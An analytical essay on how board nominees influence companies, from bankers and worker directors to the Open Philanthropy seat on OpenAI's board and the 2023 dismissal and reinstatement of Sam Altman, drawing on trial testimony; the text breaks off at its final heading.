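
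Companies usually invest more in years when they earn more cash. In this sample, an extra dollar of cash flow was associated with about 36 cents of extra investment. With a commercial banker on the board, the figure fell to about 24 cents, which suggests the company relied more on borrowed money. The effect on borrowing depended on directors whose own banks had lent to the company.

The extra lending went to companies with good credit and relatively poor investment opportunities, which are safe customers for a bank whatever they do with the money. It could have been good for shareholders if the bankers had instead helped companies that were struggling to get loans.

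Güner and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that companies appoint bankers because they already want to borrow. American banks went through a crisis starting in the late 1970s, and companies that filled board seats between 1976 and 1985 were less likely to choose a banker. The number of directors remaining from that decade could therefore predict how many bankers a company had later, for reasons unrelated to its current plans. The estimate from this method was in the same direction as their other estimates, but only marginally significant. When they repeated the test with directors appointed in the decade before the crisis, they found no relationship, as expected if the method was sound.

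Investment bankers, who earn fees from deals, had a similar record. Companies with one on the board lost about 1% more of their value in the days around a takeover bid they made, and did worse over the following three years. Their bond issues were larger, particularly when the director's own bank was involved. This part of the study compares different companies, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect.

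Financial experts without ties to a bank had little measurable effect on any outcome. The bankers didn't noticeably affect executive pay, in which their banks had no stake. These results are discouraging for a funder that hopes technical knowledge alone will give its nominee influence. But large companies already employ many people who understand finance, so one more expert may have added little. A director who understood AI risk might add more to a board made up of investors and retired executives.

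Managers also had little reason to resist the bankers, since a chief executive who wants to expand is usually happy to get a larger loan. The study shows that a nominee can lead a company to accept something its managers like, at other people's expense. A safety director could probably get more money for safety research in the same way, especially if her funder paid for some of it. The study is weaker evidence that she could get the company to hold back a profitable model, which managers would have more reason to resist.

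### Workers' representatives in Germany and Finland

Worker directors represent people whose main concern isn't the share price, which makes them a closer match for a safety director than directors from banks or hedge funds. German companies have a supervisory board that appoints and monitors the executives. Workers elect a third of it in companies with 500 to 2,000 employees, and half of it in larger ones, where shareholders keep a tie-breaking vote.

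A change in German law created an unusually clean test. Corporations registered before August 10, 1994 had to keep giving workers a third of the board seats, even if they were small, while those registered later didn't have to unless they grew past 500 employees. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (*Labor in the Boardroom*, 2019) compared corporations formed just before and just after the change. As a check, they made the same comparison for limited liability companies, whose rules hadn't changed.

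They found that worker directors had no detectable effect on wages, wage inequality within the company or workers' share of its revenue. The wage estimates were close to zero and precise enough to rule out an increase of more than about 4%, whereas American studies usually find that union members earn 10% to 20% more than similar workers.

Companies with worker directors didn't lose capital either. If anything, they had more of it than other companies. Critics had predicted that worker directors would use their power to take money out of the company, and that investors would respond by putting less in.

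*Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) gives three likely reasons for such small effects. Shareholders can always outvote the worker directors. Many European workplaces already consult their staff informally, so formal seats add less. Other institutions, such as unions that bargain for a whole industry, may already deal with the problems that board seats would address.

The third reason makes the comparison with safety directors harder. German supervisory boards don't set wages directly, so wages may be a poor measure of what worker directors achieve. Few outside institutions would do a safety director's job for her, so her seat might matter more than a worker director's. But she would have less support than a worker director has, because workers can strike and many German workplaces have elected councils with legal rights over hours and dismissals.

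#### A softer form of representation in Finland

In 1991 Finland gave workers a right to representation in companies with at least 150 employees. Companies and their staff negotiate its form, and in practice companies have mostly shared information with workers and consulted them. Jäger, Schoefer and the economist Jarkko Harju compared companies that had 150 to 250 employees before the law with companies that had 50 to 149.

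Wages rose slightly at the companies the law covered, and labor productivity rose by more. Investment and company survival showed no sign of harm. Around the time of the reform, the larger and smaller companies paid similar premiums over the average worker's wage. By 1997 the premium was about 2% at the larger companies and had disappeared at the smaller ones.

Jäger and Schoefer suspect the gains came from shared information, since the law shifted little decision-making power. They also point to a 2025 paper by Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, which found similar results after France required worker directors at large companies in 2015, even though French labor relations are more hostile. Their own comparison of ten reforms across European countries found no significant effect on wages or growth, but its estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate effects.

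The Finnish result suggests that a safety director who can't win votes might still have some influence. Managers may act differently when they have to explain their plans to someone with other priorities. But workers and managers both benefit from higher productivity, so they have a reason to use what they learn from each other. An AI company that learns its next model is dangerous, by contrast, may have to give up revenue to act on that information.

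### Three climate-minded directors at ExxonMobil

The best-known attempt to change a company's purpose through board seats took place at the oil company ExxonMobil. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a new hedge fund that owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, ran four candidates for its 12-member board. The fund argued that ExxonMobil had earned poor returns for a decade, had no credible plan for a world that used less oil, and needed outside directors who knew the energy business. Large pension funds supported the campaign, and the three biggest index fund managers each backed some of the candidates. Shareholders elected three of the four.

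In January 2022 ExxonMobil announced that it aimed to reach net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. The aim didn't cover emissions from customers burning its oil and gas, which are most of the total. The company also eventually raised its planned spending on lower-carbon projects to as much as $30 billion for 2025 to 2030, then cut that to about $20 billion in December 2025.

ExxonMobil kept expanding its main business. In October 2023 it agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, a large shale oil producer, for about $60 billion in stock. Three months later it sued two investor groups to keep their proposal for faster emissions cuts off the ballot at its annual meeting, and the groups withdrew the proposal.

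Chevron, ExxonMobil's closest American rival, had no directors from Engine No. 1. In October 2021 it announced its own aim of net-zero operational emissions by 2050, limited to oil and gas production. Two years later it agreed to buy the oil producer Hess for $53 billion, less than two weeks after ExxonMobil's Pioneer deal. So ExxonMobil might have done much the same without its new directors. But Chevron may have acted partly because it feared a similar campaign, in which case the directors' election had an effect that this comparison misses.

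Oil prices rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, which made drilling far more profitable and weakened the financial case for moving away from oil. Engine No. 1 had won its votes mostly from investors who wanted better returns, and they got them from high oil prices. Its directors held a quarter of the seats on ExxonMobil's board but had no mandate to reduce shareholders' returns for the sake of the climate.

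A safety director at a profitable AI company could face the same problem. Investors may support her as long as they believe safety protects the value of their shares. If a risky model proves very profitable, many of them will probably want the company to sell it.

### What the effective nominees had

The groups differ in how many seats they hold and what they can do if the board ignores them. In the table, "a credible way to sell" means the nominee's backers could sell their stake, or the whole company, on terms that managers would care about.

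| Nominees | A majority | Money the company still wanted | A credible way to sell | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capitalists | Often, by later rounds | Yes | Yes, once they control the board | Founders lost control and sometimes their jobs |
| Activist hedge funds | Rarely | No | Yes, on the stock market | More chief executives left, and more news leaked |
| Commercial bankers | No | Yes, as loans | No, but the bank could lend elsewhere | Companies with good credit borrowed more |
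| German worker directors | No | No | No | No detectable change in wages |
| Finnish worker representatives | No | No | No | Slightly higher wages and higher productivity |
| Engine No. 1's directors | No, 3 of 12 seats | No | Yes, but the stake was tiny | Climate targets, with little effect on oil production |
| A typical safety director | No | Rarely, after the first grant | Rarely | Too few cases to measure |

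A board majority and a continuing supply of money usually go together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to influence. The Amazon result suggests that control comes from the money, because investors got less control when startups needed less from them. The bankers had influence without a majority, but their companies wanted the loans.

Hedge funds fit this pattern less well. They have few seats and offer the company no new money, and a fund with a small stake can sell it without doing much damage. Their main advantage is that other shareholders may vote with them. Engine No. 1 won a quarter of a board this way with almost no shares of its own. A safety funder could try the same at a listed AI company, unless the founders hold enough votes to defeat any challenge. The funder would need to persuade large investment managers, who have duties to their clients and would want a financial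 argument.

The typical safety director most resembles the German worker directors. Both are in the minority on their boards, represent people who want something other than profit, and have little money to offer or withhold. If safety directors have similar effects, they will usually make little difference to decisions that executives and investors care about. They may make more difference where their aims overlap with those of executives and investors, as the Finnish representatives seem to have done.

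A funder could change some of the entries in her row. It might pay in installments that depend on the company keeping its safety commitments, buy a significant stake, or provide something the company can't easily get elsewhere, such as trusted outside testing. Few foundations could offer enough money to influence a company that spends billions on computing power, so expertise or credibility seems more promising than cash.

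These studies measure ordinary outcomes such as wages, loans and share prices, averaged over many companies. Such averages could easily miss the rare emergencies for which a safety funder mostly wants its director. If each company faced one decision every ten years in which a safety director's vote or warning would be decisive, a one-year study of 11 boards, like the one of Israeli board minutes, would include about one such decision on average and could easily include none. The weak average results are good evidence against expecting steady influence from a minority seat, but much weaker evidence about how much the seat would help in a crisis.

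## The OpenAI seat that came with a 2017 grant

Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from March 2017 until the fall of 2021 under a grant from Open Philanthropy. This is the clearest case of a safety-focused funder getting a board seat at a frontier AI company. It is also unusually well documented, because a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, later made many early emails public.

### The terms of the grant

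OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a broader grant of $10 million a year for three years in general support, with a board seat for Karnofsky. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It hoped to improve careers for people who wanted to do safety research, and expected to get to know leading researchers and learn which ways of reducing AI risk were most likely to work.

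The two sides had ties before the grant. In a June 2015 email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman suggested to Musk that five people govern the lab they were planning. One was Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy judged OpenAI and DeepMind to be the two labs most worth getting involved with, largely on the views of its technical advisors. Two of those advisors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this and consulted other labs and safety organizations before deciding, but readers couldn't tell how much of the favorable judgment came from OpenAI's own employees.

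### The for-profit plan

OpenAI's leaders soon wanted to change the structure of the nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had just funded. According to OpenAI (2024), they and Musk had agreed by the summer of 2017 that a for-profit was the next step. In July, four months after the grant, co-founder Greg Brockman outlined for Musk a path in which OpenAI would remain a nonprofit only until the end of the year.

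In September Musk sketched a board for the new company. He would appoint four directors, common shareholders would elect three, and each new lead investor or ally would probably get one. The plan reserved no seat for past donors to the nonprofit. Karnofsky could therefore have kept his seat on the nonprofit's board while the important decisions moved to the new company's board. Musk didn't expect the seat count to matter much, since in his experience a single director's vote almost never decided anything.

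Karnofsky heard about the for-profit plan and apparently objected. On September 22 Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk's, told Musk that, according to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked" and might offer substantially more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, but hadn't committed to anything. Altman had floated a figure of $100 million. This third-hand report is the best public evidence that Karnofsky tried to change a major decision. The pressure he reportedly used was a possible donation, which doesn't require a board seat.

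OpenAI dropped the plan that week, but Karnofsky probably wasn't the main reason. Talks with Musk had just collapsed over how much control he would have. Two days before Zilis's report, Musk had said he would stop funding OpenAI until the other founders firmly committed to staying.

The reprieve ended about 18 months later, in March 2019, when OpenAI (2019) announced a commercial company called OpenAI LP. Karnofsky was still a director. The nonprofit's board controlled the new company, whose first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. If three of the eight directors had stakes and Karnofsky didn't, he would have had one vote in five on such questions. Altman told Musk in a 2022 message that the board could cancel all equity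 if safety required it.

A safety director would want terms like these, and Karnofsky may have helped to get them. But others were already working toward similar terms. In January 2018 Brockman argued that OpenAI should remain a nonprofit if possible and owe a duty to humanity. By that March Altman was considering capping investors' returns at 50 times their money.

OpenAI's need for money explains the change better than anything that happened on the board. In a draft of the 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it hadn't been able to raise the billions it needed as a nonprofit. Even the $100 million Altman had mentioned would have covered only a small part of that, so Karnofsky had little to bargain with.

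### From four directors to nine

After Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI (2018) listed only four directors: Karnofsky and the founders Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. One vote in four was the largest share Karnofsky ever had, but under Delaware's default rules, the three founders could have held a valid meeting and passed any measure without him.

OpenAI then added directors, usually for their business or policy experience. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reconstructs the membership from tax filings and archived web pages. The last addition before Karnofsky's final months was Will Hurd, a former congressman appointed in May 2021 for his knowledge of public policy (OpenAI, 2021).

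| Date | Directors | Karnofsky's share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | 6 | 17% |
| February 2018 | 4 | 25% |
| March 2019 | 8 | 12.5% |
| May 2021 | 9 | 11% |

He probably lost less influence than these percentages imply. By March 2019 five of the eight directors came from outside the company. If Karnofsky had persuaded the other four, the five could have outvoted the three executives, which was impossible a year earlier. There is no public sign that the outsiders voted as a group in those years.

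### Karnofsky's departure and Toner's arrival

The three-year grant ended in about March 2020, and Karnofsky stayed on the board for roughly another year and a half. By then Daniela Amodei, now his wife, had left OpenAI and was building Anthropic with her brother. Karnofsky resigned in the fall of 2021, citing the potential conflict of interest. Loeber found no announcement from the time, but OpenAI removed Karnofsky's name from its website between October and November.

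By 2021, the personal ties that had made OpenAI seem a promising partner in 2017 had therefore led Open Philanthropy to lose its director on OpenAI's board. A funder in 2017 could reasonably have expected some researchers at a leading lab to leave eventually and start another one, and Karnofsky was about to marry into a researcher's family. Nobody could have predicted Anthropic in detail.

OpenAI had already appointed Helen Toner on September 8. She was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. The Wikipedia article *Helen Toner* reports that Karnofsky invited her to take his place, and that Open Philanthropy had funded the center's creation with a $55 million grant. In its announcement, OpenAI (2021) presented her as its own choice and didn't mention Karnofsky or any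 funder's rights.

Open Philanthropy probably had no right to choose Karnofsky's successor. Its public account of the grant gave a three-year term for the payments, but no term for the seat and no procedure for replacing him. Karnofsky later described the arrangement as a board seat "for a few years." Loeber thought the seat appeared permanent, but a reader replied that the deal had covered only three years, so Karnofsky could suggest Toner but not impose her. The reader's version fits the other evidence better. The grant agreement could settle the matter, but neither Open Philanthropy nor OpenAI appears to have published it.

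OpenAI's known process for choosing directors also suggests that Open Philanthropy couldn't decide who took the seat. In November 2015 Altman planned for the existing board to elect its outside members by majority vote. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer quoted in Willison (2023), said that replacements in 2023 also depended on a board majority. Toner would therefore have needed support from Karnofsky's colleagues on the board, who could have picked someone else despite his suggestion.

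So the seat only partly passed the first test, which is whether it lasts until it is needed. Karnofsky's successor, Toner, was someone Open Philanthropy had reason to trust, and she later took part in the 2023 dismissal of Altman. But this continuity depended on goodwill, and Open Philanthropy couldn't have enforced it if relations had worsened before 2021.

### What Karnofsky could learn

Karnofsky was probably much better informed than most outside directors, at least at first. He planned weekly visits that would include staff meetings, and he lived with two of OpenAI's researchers. A director with such contacts can hear about a problem long before it appears in a board paper.

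But Christiano and both Amodeis had left OpenAI by the time Karnofsky resigned. The departures that gave him a conflict of interest also meant he lost some of the insiders most likely to tell him what was going on.

It is less clear what OpenAI formally told Karnofsky. From June 2017, Sutskever sent written research updates every two weeks to a small group that included Musk. Karnofsky isn't among the recipients named in *OpenAI Email Archives*, though one name is blacked out. He also doesn't appear as a sender or recipient in the emails about that summer's for-profit negotiations, though he was already a director. This is only weak evidence that the founders left him out, because the collection comes from a dispute with Musk and consists mostly of messages involving Musk. Karnofsky had heard about the for-profit by late September, at least two months after Brockman and Musk began discussing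 it.

A funder negotiating a similar grant could ask for regular written updates like those Musk got. Under the 2017 grant, such updates would have continued after the nominee's friends left.

### Whether he changed anything

OpenAI changed its mind on its main disagreement with Open Philanthropy before Karnofsky joined the board. OpenAI had at first emphasized spreading AI as widely as possible, while Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might need to stay secret. In January 2016, 14 months before the grant, Sutskever was already telling his co-founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building very capable AI. By the time of the grant, Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement. OpenAI's later decisions to hold back some of its models are therefore weak evidence that the seat influenced the company.

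A better candidate is the OpenAI Charter of April 2018, a public statement of principles separate from the certificate of incorporation. It committed OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. Karnofsky was one of very few directors at the time and might have pressed for this kind of commitment. But when Altman sent Musk the draft, he didn't mention who had wanted which clause.

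OpenAI also had safety-minded employees who raised concerns themselves. In January 2018, when the founders were considering selling a cryptocurrency to raise money, Altman reported that the safety team had many concerns. Musk refused to support the sale, Brockman said the founders had been coming to the same view, and OpenAI abandoned the plan. If Karnofsky also argued against it, his influence would be very hard to separate from theirs.

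The people who know most about the seat describe its effects only in general terms. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with safety funders and researchers, Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky kept safety and governance concerns on the agenda and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz wasn't sure what else anyone could legally share. Another commenter remembered an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the seat had led to positive changes she couldn't describe because of a confidentiality agreement. That may well be true, but the account is secondhand and outsiders can't check it.

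Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He accepted that faster AI progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about AI risk than whatever company would have existed in its place. He valued the chance to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, though he didn't name any that he had changed.

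These accounts deserve some weight because Moskovitz and Karnofsky had access to facts that their critics lacked, but they also had obvious reasons to think well of their own grant. On the third test, changing a decision and making the change last, the public evidence from 2017 to 2021 includes no confirmed success. The director could still have had real influence, because when a director persuades a chief executive in private, the minutes show only a unanimous vote.

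Open Philanthropy had planned to review the grant informally every year and more thoroughly after three years, asking among other things whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. When forum users later looked for Karnofsky's verdict, the best source anyone offered was the podcast interview. A funder could make such a review much more informative by writing down, before each major decision, what it expects the company to do without its director's advice. It could keep those predictions private for years and still learn from them.

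### What OpenAI got in return

OpenAI's plans suggest that the money mattered more to it than Hoffman assumed in 2017. In July 2017 it had 55 employees, and Sutskever wanted to expand its computing cluster from 600 specialized chips to 5,000. He estimated the expansion would cost up to $12 million to build and $5–6 million to run over the following year. One year of Open Philanthropy's money would have paid for more than half of the total.

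That makes the grant look more useful to OpenAI, but it also strengthens the worry that the grant sped up AI development. Moskovitz doubted that it had. He thought that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round sooner, or perhaps got more from its other donors, and he saw essentially no chance that it would have failed to start. A skeptical commenter compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. On those numbers, $30 million gives a lab with no other money a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. It raises the chance from 63% to 73% for a lab that already has $100 million, and makes almost no difference for one that has a billion. The grant's effect therefore depends on how much OpenAI could count on receiving of the billion dollars pledged at its founding, and by September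 2017 Musk was threatening to withhold his share.

Hoffman also saw the deal as an exchange of endorsements, and at least one person reacted as he feared. In the forum discussion *Why aren't you freaking out about OpenAI?*, a commenter recalled being alarmed at first, then deciding that a board seat must be very useful for steering OpenAI in a safer direction. The commenter worried even less after learning that Christiano and other trusted people had joined. We can't tell from one comment how common this reaction was. But if many potential critics relaxed for the same reason, the seat reduced outside pressure on OpenAI whether or not Karnofsky was achieving anything inside.

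Open Philanthropy said openly that it hoped a close relationship with a leading lab would give safety research more legitimacy. The lab would almost inevitably gain legitimacy from safety researchers in return. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much safer OpenAI became. One forum user thought the trade would be amazingly good if the grant made the AI race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. Another leaned toward thinking that even a 0.1% speedup would do more harm than the extra focus would do good, but said a decent counterargument could change their mind. Both made up their numbers, since nobody has published an estimate of how much Karnofsky's presence changed OpenAI's priorities.

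## OpenAI's 2023 dismissal of its chief executive and the board that followed

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four were leaving the board. This is still the only full test of a frontier AI company's board using its votes to overrule its chief executive. Karnofsky had suggested one of the four, Helen Toner, as his successor, so the episode also shows what a director trusted by a safety funder could do in a crisis.

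Most of the evidence about the directors' reasons comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the charity Musk had helped to fund. The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Witnesses were describing events more than two years old, and some had a lot at stake. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who voted for the dismissal, still held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

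### Six directors and four votes

| Director | Main job | On November 17 | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Lost his job and board seat | Chief executive again, and back on the board in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI's president and board chair | Lost his board seat and quit the company | President again, without a board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist | Voted for dismissal | Left the board, then the company in 2024 |
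| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Voted for dismissal | Stayed on the board |
| Helen Toner | Policy researcher at Georgetown | Voted for dismissal | Left the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted for dismissal | Left the board |

The four had only recently become a majority. OpenAI had nine directors at the start of 2023, but Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis left in March, and Will Hurd left a few months later to run for president. If all three had stayed and supported Altman, he would have won five to four. In an October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it hadn't seemed feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

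Brockman testified that some directors wanted Zilis off the board after learning that Musk was the father of her twins, but that he and Altman persuaded them to keep her, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. She left the board when Musk started his own AI company. The safety-minded directors therefore got their majority because other directors had conflicts of interest or changed careers, which no funder could have planned.

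Toner's seat was in danger that fall. In October she published a paper that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic and criticized OpenAI. He thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed her leaving with Altman and, at least at one point, supported it. Company insiders held three of the six board seats, so if all three opposed her, they would need only one of the other two outsiders to vote with them to remove her.

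### Five days in November

The directors announced the dismissal in a short public statement. They said a review had found that Altman was not consistently candid with them and that the board "no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI" (O'Brien, 2023). They gave no examples of the alleged lack of candor. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

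That weekend, by Sutskever's account, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know whether Toner or Anthropic had reached out first. The directors spoke to Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. Sutskever strongly opposed the idea. He remembered the other directors as much more open to it, and Toner as the most supportive.

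In the same deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked about Toner's link to Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy's link to Karnofsky, and Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei. Sutskever's testimony does not show that Toner was acting for any of them. Still, a safety advocate on a board who dismisses a chief executive should expect opponents to point out such connections.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch. Murati had advocated for Altman's return, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of computing power, then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI lab.

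By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter to the directors, threatening to resign and join the new lab unless the whole board stepped down and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, three days after voting for the dismissal.

The two sides settled late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo on a new board, with Taylor as chair. Altman and Brockman stayed off the board at first, and the new directors commissioned an outside review of what had happened. The departing directors got these concessions in return for leaving, but they had wanted much more on Friday.

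### Why the dismissal failed

#### The board's legal power held

Nobody overturned the vote. The four directors were a majority of the board, and no shareholders had the power to replace them over the weekend. WilmerHale, the law firm that carried out the outside review, concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. That finding is more believable because OpenAI published it in a summary approved by a board that had strong reasons to back Altman.

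Microsoft had no legal way to reverse the decision either. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the trial that it had approval rights over some transactions but no majority on the board, even though it had supplied most of the outside investment. Musk later asked the court to remove Altman, among other things. In May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims. The case therefore produced a lot of testimony about Altman's firing but no ruling on whether the directors had been right to fire him.

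The directors could have stayed in office and refused to take Altman back, but they gave in because they expected little of the company to remain if they did not.

#### What the directors weren't told

The directors' complaints about the information they received went back at least a year. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), this didn't surprise her because she was "used to the board not being very informed". In a 2024 podcast, she had said that Altman didn't tell the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he gave directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions.

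McCauley gave a similar account. She had liked OpenAI's nonprofit structure because it seemed built to resist pressure from investors, but it could only work if the company's leaders kept the board informed. She testified that by 2023 the directors had "real doubs that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she was also concerned about Altman's resistance to oversight and what senior executives were saying about him.

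Some of those executives confirmed part of this under oath. Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and that he was at times deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She was probably the board's most important source, since Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in his 52-page memo against Altman came from her.

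The directors therefore had two insiders willing to tell them things the chief executive wouldn't. Few outside directors have that much help, yet they were still unsure of basic facts. Part of the memo concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, needed a safety review before release. For that part, Sutskever relied on Murati's account of what Altman had said. He later admitted that he didn't know whether the review had happened, or whether Altman had supported or opposed it.

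Musk's lawyers claimed at trial that Altman had skipped the review and falsely told others that it wasn't required. This allegation was the most relevant to a safety director. David Schizer, a law professor they had hired as an expert, was asked to assume it was true and said a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

According to OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. Toner and McCauley's accounts are compatible with this, because neither claimed that the board was trying to stop a dangerous model. They thought they could no longer oversee the company, including its safety work, because they couldn't rely on what they were told. We can therefore learn a lot from the dismissal about whether a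 board can remove an executive it distrusts, but less about whether it can hold back a product.

#### A rushed and secret process

Sutskever sent his memo only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". The directors probably needed secrecy to reach a vote, but it also kept them from checking their evidence, preparing a successor or finding out how the staff would react.

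Sutskever didn't speak to several people whose experiences his memo described, and he knew of no other director who had. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He had suggested in the memo that directors talk to certain employees but didn't know whether any did. His view of Altman hadn't changed by 2025, though he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also said the process was rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience.

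WilmerHale criticized the process on similar grounds, finding that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable and had not warned key stakeholders, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. The firm accepted that the directors' public statement accurately described their reasons. It also found that Altman's conduct didn't mandate his removal, though a board can have good reasons to replace a chief executive without being obliged to.

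OpenAI never published the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, so outsiders can't check how WilmerHale weighed more than 30,000 documents and dozens of interviews. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back, though Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence.

The board's choice of interim leaders shows how little it had prepared, since neither would defend its decision to dismiss Altman. It first appointed Murati, a likely ally inside the company who had supplied much of the evidence against him, but she promptly worked for his return. It then appointed Shear, an outsider, who threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing.

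The directors had screenshots they could have released, but doing so might have exposed Murati as a source and invited a lawsuit, so they had decent reasons to hold back. However, they could have agreed with her before the vote on a few documents she was willing to stand behind. If she had refused, they would at least have learned that they had almost nothing to show the staff.

#### The threat to leave

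Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees "to feel strongly either way". WilmerHale likewise found that the directors didn't anticipate that the dismissal would destabilize OpenAI. In terms of the earlier dismissal calculation, they seem to have put the risk of a mass departure near zero.

Employees had several reasons to sign. Many admired Altman, and they had just been told that he was gone but not what he had done. In their letter they complained that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations and had shown by their conduct that they weren't competent to oversee OpenAI. McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and calling the dismissal "an evil coup".

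Employees also had a financial reason to oppose the board. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell some of their shares to outside investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. An employee could sincerely believe that the board had behaved badly and also stand to lose a house deposit, or several million dollars, if the dismissal stood. It isn't clear from the letter which reason mattered more, and the answer probably varied from person to person.

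Sutskever's reversal is better documented. He testified that he signed to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He denied having worried about his own shares that weekend. By his account, even someone who still thought Altman should go could decide that removing him wasn't worth the likely damage.

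Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that it could be consistent. Legally, she had a point, since she was a director of a charity. But the staff heard about the remark and quoted it in their letter, where it must have read as if the board was prepared to lose them all.

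Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff also weakened Toner's argument. Microsoft had a license to much of OpenAI's technology, owned the computers OpenAI used and promised to match employees' pay. If OpenAI had been destroyed and its staff had moved, they could have continued much the same work within weeks at an ordinary company with no nonprofit board, and OpenAI's board would have lost its influence over that work.

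We don't know how many people would have left. Some might have been reluctant to work for a giant software company, and signing was easy once most colleagues had. But the directors couldn't safely test this, because the company might have collapsed by the time they learned the answer.

Employees' threat to leave seems to me the decisive reason the board lost, though the board's poor preparation made the threat much worse. If the board had published its evidence and named a respected successor, some employees might not have signed the letter, but those steps wouldn't have removed Microsoft's offer to hire them or restored the share sale. To survive the weekend, the board would have needed to speak to Microsoft before firing Altman, and Microsoft might well have told him.

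### Altman's account

Altman rejects the charge of dishonesty. He testified that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", and said of the 2023 directors, "I was not trying to deceive the Board". He attributed the dismissal to misunderstandings, a breakdown of trust and a big difference of opinion. When Musk's lawyer asked about McCauley's accusation that Altman had created a toxic culture of lying, Altman said he wasn't aware of it in those words.

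Altman's side has some merit. The directors never showed him their evidence and asked him to respond, and much of it was one executive's account of conversations with others. The chief executive of a company that doubles in size every year will sometimes tell people different things because plans change. Sutskever faulted Altman for failing to give Dario Amodei a clear yes or no years earlier, when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, but that sounds more like avoiding a fight than lying.

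On the other hand, Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati described much the same behavior, and Sutskever and Murati had worked with Altman every day. Those two also cared enough about the company's survival to sign a letter calling for his return, so they weren't simply his enemies. I find it hard to believe that all four misread him in the same way. The outside review found against the directors on the separate question of whether his conduct justified dismissal, though it didn't quite say they were wrong.

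### The board after the settlement

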